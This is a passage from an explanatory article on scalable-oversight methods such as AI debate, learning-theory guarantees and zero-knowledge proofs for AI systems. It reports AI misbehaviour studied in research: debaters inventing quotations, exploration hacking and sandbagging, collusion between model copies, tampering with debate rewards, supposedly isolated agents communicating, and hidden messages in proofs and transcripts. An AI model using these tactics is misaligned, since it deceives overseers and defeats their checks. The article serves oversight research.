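Bob was less reassuring. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Developers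 can notice that a critic always wins even if they don't know any of the true answers, but they might miss one who wins unfairly in a few cases.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy almost to the level of the earlier debates with the stronger judge. But the arguments were often dishonest. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and she answered with accusations in capital letters.

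Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a similar setup, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions again improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. In runs of this kind, some critics learned to agree with a solution at first and attack it in their last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Solutions can still improve because correct ones are a little more likely to survive the attacks. That may be enough for someone who will use only the opening answer, as the 2018 proposal intends, but the debaters' play is still far from the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for.

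The judge in these debates also had to do more than check one small point. It had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Her answer could be right even if her reasoning was flawed, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

Stable win rates don't show that self-play has reached an equilibrium, because both players may be improving at the same pace or cycling through the same strategies. Irving and colleagues described a case in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

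Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the other way round. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for roughly the first 40 per cent. After that, neither clearly improved, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but the test compares only strategies that training had already produced, so it would miss a much better strategy that neither player had tried.

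Bob's lack of progress had at least one other cause. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward him for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge was too hard to sway, or its feedback too noisy, for him to learn to convince it.

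The prover-estimator experiment by Guan and Hou went much worse. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on questions from QuALITY, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The theory recommends updating the estimator more often than the prover, so they updated it five times as often. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent in the smallest model, and its estimates did not reliably improve in any of the three. The provers often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it.

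Guan and Hou conclude that equilibrium incentives don't automatically produce behaviour that a network can learn. That is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence about this protocol. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so it can't show what a prover would learn from the incentives. The debates were also short, and training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. The experiment mainly shows that small models can't yet play the game well enough to test the theorem.

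### What learning theory guarantees

In the theory of repeated games, a player's *regret* is how much more the player would have won by using the best single strategy in every game. When two players learn by repeating a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium if both players' average regret per game shrinks towards zero.

Standard methods keep a score for every possible move, which is impractical for debates because there are too many possible statements. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that each player has an oracle, representing an AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

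An exact best reply is not enough, because it makes the player predictable. Suppose Alice wins if she shows the same side of a coin as Bob. If she always shows the side that Bob has shown most often, he can work out her choice and show the other one. She can prevent this by adding random noise to her tally of his choices before she chooses. An oracle that finds the best reply to such a noisy tally is called *smooth*.

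With a smooth oracle, a player who chooses among N statements has a total regret of at most about √(T ln N) after T debates. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 693, so about 69,000 debates would bring the average regret down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. If the oracle gives only exact best replies, the regret of any efficient method can grow to about √N, and the player might need around 2⁵⁰⁰ debates. The paper also gives a method that limits the gain from replacing every use of one statement with another, which matters for games that aren't zero-sum.

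The theorem assumes an oracle that does the hardest part of training a debater, finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments in a single step. Gradient descent adjusts a network a little at a time and may never find that argument. The guarantee also applies to average play over all the debates, so the last version of the network may be worse. And the guarantee is only of an equilibrium of the game with the given judge, so if the judge prefers long critiques, players may converge on writing them.

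The same paper includes a small test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as both debaters and judge, on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. Instead of training the models, the researchers added noise to the feedback the debaters received, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. Doing both made correct verdicts more frequent (p = 0.045), but because the researchers tried three variants, this is only slight evidence that noise helps.

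### Arguments that a model never tries

A network may miss a good argument by chance, but it could also avoid it on purpose. In **exploration hacking**, a model withholds some moves during training so that training never rewards them. Suppose a model gets eight attempts to criticise each answer. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning the decisive flaw, the flaw will come up at least once for about 57 per cent of answers, and training can reinforce the attempts that mention it. If the model deliberately lowers that chance to one in 10,000, the flaw will come up for fewer than one answer in a thousand.

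In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform on purpose in this way. Some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning on tasks in biosecurity and AI research while doing well on related tasks. The paper also reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they have enough information about their training. The researchers regard exploration hacking as a possible failure, and their results don't show that models already do it in ordinary training.

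No theorem about equilibria rules out a model that withholds a winning argument. Such theorems apply only when no debater has a better strategy available, and this model has one. In training, it looks the same as a model that can't find the argument. Training a copy of the withholding model further may not expose the problem, because the copy may hold back in the same way. Developers can test for hidden ability on questions with known answers, as the experiment on classifying Alice's solutions did, but people need debate most for questions whose answers they don't know.

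Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test, in which they instructed Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told Bob to mislead the judge. Alice's accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak despite her instructions. This was probably because she still gave some right answers, which earned higher rewards. If a model consistently withheld right answers, training would have none to reinforce.

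### Debaters who stop competing

The zero-sum rewards in debate discourage collusion if each debater tries to maximize only its own reward. But the two debaters are often copies of one model, and a model that tried to maximize the sum of both copies' rewards would lose nothing by colluding, because that sum is always the same. If Alice lies and Bob doesn't point it out, she may receive 1 and he 0, which is the same total as in an honest debate.

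Training still pushes against collusion, because it rewards Bob separately for any objection that wins. The collusion lasts only if Bob avoids trying such objections, which is exploration hacking. The copies may not need to exchange messages to coordinate, since each can work out what the other is likely to do.

Irving and colleagues also considered an AI system that could break into the software running the debate and change the rewards so that both sides always win. They suggested that Bob could win by pointing out what Alice was trying to do, but if the attack succeeds, he wins without saying anything. They also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. An honest opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, but debaters who wanted to cooperate could also use this access to coordinate easily.

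Proofs with several provers, by contrast, fail if the provers can communicate during questioning. Cross-examination and rewinding depend on similar isolation. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other, so developers can't assume this isolation holds.

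## What the verifier learns beyond the verdict: zero knowledge and its limits

AI safety researchers took completeness and soundness from the 1985 paper on interactive proofs, but most of them left out zero knowledge, which the same paper introduced. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and conveys nothing else. This matters when an AI system bases its answer on data that the person checking the answer must not see. For example, an employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights but have no right to read their medical records.

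### Three colours in locked boxes

In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed how to prove any statement in NP without revealing its certificate. Their main protocol is about colouring maps. Suppose a map has 100 roads, and the prover knows how to colour the towns with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. One round goes as follows:

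1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that red might become blue and blue green. It puts each town's new colour in a locked box that bears the town's name.
2. The verifier picks a road at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes of the two towns on that road.
4. The verifier opens the two boxes and rejects the claim if the colours are the same.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one road will expose the prover, and the verifier picks that road with probability at least 1/100. A cheating prover therefore goes undetected for 500 rounds with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because in each round it sees only two different colours chosen at random. It can't combine what it sees in different rounds, because the prover reshuffles the colours each time.

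When the two parties are not in the same room, encryption replaces the boxes. The prover encrypts each colour using random bits, as in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. To reveal a colour, it sends the colour and the random bits, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check them. Each ciphertext has only one possible decryption, so the prover can't change a colour after the verifier asks its question.

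The simulator doesn't have a colouring. It guesses which road the verifier will pick, encrypts two different colours for the towns at that road's ends, and encrypts a 0 for every other town. If the verifier picks another road, the simulator rewinds the verifier and tries again, which takes about 100 attempts per round. The verifier can't distinguish the encrypted zeros from an encrypted real colouring without breaking the encryption, so the protocol's zero-knowledge property depends on semantic security.

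The protocol covers all of NP because a standard procedure turns any NP statement into a map that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement is true. The same procedure turns a certificate for the statement into a valid colouring, so anyone who has a certificate can prove the statement in polynomial time without revealing the certificate.

### Proofs about neural networks

An AI company may want to show customers that it is running the model it advertises, without revealing the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review zero-knowledge proof systems for this purpose. Many of these systems use sum-check for the network's matrix multiplications and lookup tables for its other operations. Some prove that a particular model produced an output, others that a training step used the declared data, and others that a finished model has some property.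 Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes more than 13 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids some of this work by letting an auditor check properties of a trained model without replaying its training. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster system, which proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but that figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four vendors offered such proofs, and rated the technique as still needing research and development.

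These proofs show that a computation ran as declared, but not that its result is true or safe. They are possible because a neural network is an explicit computation, unlike an assessment of someone's fitness for work, which depends on a physician's opinion.

### A secret that the verifier has to read

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, asked whether zero-knowledge proofs exist for computations that consult an oracle, such as a physician or a laboratory. Barbara and colleagues had already proved that some of these computations have no succinct arguments, so Chiesa and colleagues didn't require the verifier to be quick. They proved that some of these computations have no zero-knowledge proof even when the prover and verifier can work for much longer than the computation takes.

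One of their examples is a company whose AI system has designed a drug. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but its structure is a trade secret. In a simplified version, each candidate molecule has a label of m bits, and the laboratory runs m tests on it. The results form a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, where 0 means the molecule passed a test and 1 means it failed. The company claims that some row contains only zeros, and it keeps that row's label secret.

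For the proof, Chiesa and colleagues fill the table with random bits. With three tests, it might look like this:

| Candidate | Real results | Results that a cheating prover pretends to see |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 1 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 111 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

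No candidate passes all three tests, so the claim is false. The cheating prover picks a candidate at random, here 101, and pretends that 101 passed all three. It then runs the honest prover's program on 101 with the altered results, while the verifier consults the real laboratory.

Unless the verifier asks about candidate 101, it can't tell which set of results is real. If the altered results were real, the claim would be true and the prover honest, so completeness would require the verifier to accept. Because the altered results are false, soundness requires it to reject. The verifier can satisfy both conditions only by asking about candidate 101, which requires knowing the label. An honest prover therefore can't convince the verifier without revealing the secret.

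The verifier could not have found the secret alone. With 100 tests, a million queries would have less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of turning up a molecule that passes them all.

The proof also rules out *witness hiding*, a weaker requirement under which the verifier may learn something about the secret but can't recover a complete certificate. Chiesa and colleagues show that the verifier's chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one, and being able to work out a passing candidate must add up to at least 36 per cent. If the first two are 1 per cent each, the verifier can work out a passing candidate for at least 34 per cent of random tables. Only about 37 per cent of such tables have exactly one passing candidate, which leaves little room to keep the secret.

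Real test results are not independent random bits, so the theorem doesn't show that every real assessment lacks a zero-knowledge proof. But there is also a practical obstacle, because a partner who wants to repeat a test needs a sample of the molecule and can analyse it to find the molecule's structure. Spot checks are enough for Chen and colleagues' robust computations, but they don't avoid this problem, because a single check may reveal the whole structure.

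A second prover doesn't protect the secret either, although it makes succinct verification possible. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge as a single verifier who questions her. This combined verifier reaches the right verdict whenever the debate does, so by the same theorem it learns the secret, even if Bob and the judge both follow the rules.

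### An oracle that signs its answers

In the drug example, the verifier can trust a test result only if it asks the laboratory directly. Chiesa and colleagues remove this requirement by having the oracle sign its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. In the medical example, the physician would sign each question together with her answer.

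The AI system does not send the employer these questions and signed answers, because the questions might reveal what is in the medical records. Instead, it proves in zero knowledge that it has a list of questions and answers that supports its conclusion and carries valid signatures. Anyone with the list could check this without consulting the physician, so the claim is an NP statement, which the three-colouring protocol can handle. Chiesa and colleagues use a more efficient kind of proof, which also lets the verifier do much less work than the original computation required.

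The AI system has to prove that it possesses the list, because a list with forged signatures always exists mathematically, even though nobody can feasibly find one without the key. The claim also has to identify the employee, or the AI system could use someone else's records.

The employer now has to trust the physician to sign only her genuine answers and to keep her key safe. The employee has to trust her too, because she sees the questions. A laboratory can sign its measurements in the same way, and trusted hardware can sign the answers of a database or an AI model. A signature proves where an answer came from, but not that it is correct.

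Chiesa and colleagues also propose signed oracles as a new approach to scalable oversight that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. This approach would work for the contract with one bad passage among 400, because the prover could not alter the expert's verdict on that passage. But the expert would first have to read and sign all 400 passages, so the approach saves only the verifier's time. In a debate, by contrast, a person has to give only the last answer.

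### What a dishonest prover can reveal

Goldreich and colleagues describe zero knowledge as a property of the "predetermined prover", which follows the protocol. Soundness covers dishonest provers, but only stops them from proving false claims. Neither condition limits what else a dishonest prover tells the verifier.

The three-colouring protocol lets a dishonest prover pass extra information to the verifier. Suppose that encrypting a colour takes 128 random bits, which the prover reveals when it opens a box. The verifier checks only that the bits match the ciphertext, so the prover can use them to encode a message instead of choosing them at random. The colouring of a map with 60 towns fits into 120 bits, at two bits per town. If the prover uses the same 128 bits for every box, it can reveal the whole colouring in one round and still pass every check.

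In the medical example, the prover is the AI system. It can't prove a false conclusion, but the employee's privacy depends on the system following its program, which people overseeing an untrusted AI system can't assume.

### Hidden messages in a truthful debate

A prover may also want to influence the verifier on a question nobody asked. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues correctly that it is, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance is the cause. Many true observations would win the debate, and she can choose the ones that point towards poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion about the maintenance that nobody has checked.

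Even a single choice between correct answers can carry information. Suppose a list has four faulty entries, three in one half and one in the other, and Alice has to name one of them. If she picks at random, her answer comes from the half with more faults three times in four, so it is a clue about where most of the faults are. She can also choose the half deliberately to send any yes-or-no message.

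Holland and colleagues measure how much a debater can convey in the protocol for noisy human judgements, where Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step. She can't control the random numbers that turn each probability into an answer, but she can raise all her probabilities slightly to signal one thing or lower them to signal another. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors, because even honest estimates are inexact. For a computation with K = 1, Holland and colleagues prove that a shift of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, changes Alice's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until she has conveyed the whole message.

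Suppose every honest probability is 50 per cent, and Alice shifts them all up or all down by 0.04 percentage points. Someone can then guess the direction by counting the "yes" answers in the transcript.

| Rounds | Chance of guessing Alice's message correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50.3% |
| 1 million | 79% |
| 10 million | 99.4% |

A short debate therefore conveys almost nothing in this way. But the protocol is meant for long computations and has one round for every step. Holland and colleagues also assume that the verifier sees the whole transcript if nobody stops the debate. A judge who read only one disputed step would learn much less, but developers may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them later.

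To remedy this, Holland and colleagues give Bob a second kind of challenge, in which he claims that Alice's estimates have leaned in one direction over the last W rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many rounds but a steady shift doesn't, so a longer window exposes a smaller shift. In this example, the theorem requires a window of 278 rounds to expose a shift of 0.04 points. An Alice who shifts her estimates this much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time.

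The drawback is that the judge must check every round in the window. If each round takes about 20 million human judgements, as many as a disputed step in the original protocol, the total is about 5.5 billion.

The test also detects only a consistent shift in one direction. If Alice shifted her estimates up in odd rounds and down in even ones, the average would stay close to zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could still decode the message. She could also make the shift too small to detect within the window and spread the message over more rounds, about four times as many if she halved the shift. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep transcripts free of hidden messages. Because the test works by averaging numbers, it can't detect which true facts about a bridge Alice chose to leave out.

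### Choosing among good answers

In *Unexploitable search*, Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025) describe the **exploitable search problem**, which is similar but builds up over many tasks. When a task has many good solutions, a model can earn full reward and still choose the ones that serve a hidden aim. A model that writes software might prefer versions that make later attacks easier. One that advises on research might give sound advice but never mention certain mistakes. Rewarding honesty doesn't solve the problem, because a question may have many honest answers.

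One possible remedy is to restrict the model's choice with an arbitrary rule, such as accepting only answers whose hash has a certain value. But UK AISI points out that a model could keep rewording its preferred answer until its hash matched.

Hilton and colleagues propose a game instead. Bob secretly chooses a test that flags some answers as harmful, and Alice answers without seeing the test. Bob wins if the test flags her answer and he can produce a similarly good one that it doesn't flag. Otherwise Alice wins. If she regularly favored certain answers, Bob could choose a test that flags them, so when both players have unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to pick at random among all the best answers.

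Hilton and colleagues expect at least half of Alice's answers to be harmless if every harmful answer is a harmless one with a flaw that someone could remove without losing much reward. One critic objected that the game might make a model that would otherwise always behave well give harmful answers half the time, and preferred to train models to stay close to what careful people would write. The proposers replied that the critic's approach requires people who can do the work themselves, which they don't want to assume for advanced AI research. They also don't know how well the game works when the players have limited computing power.

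UK AISI lists exploitable search among its open problems. It asks whether one could prove that a model chooses arbitrarily among equally good answers. Developers could also narrow the model's choice of answers until its performance drops, but a model might underperform on purpose to make them stop too early.
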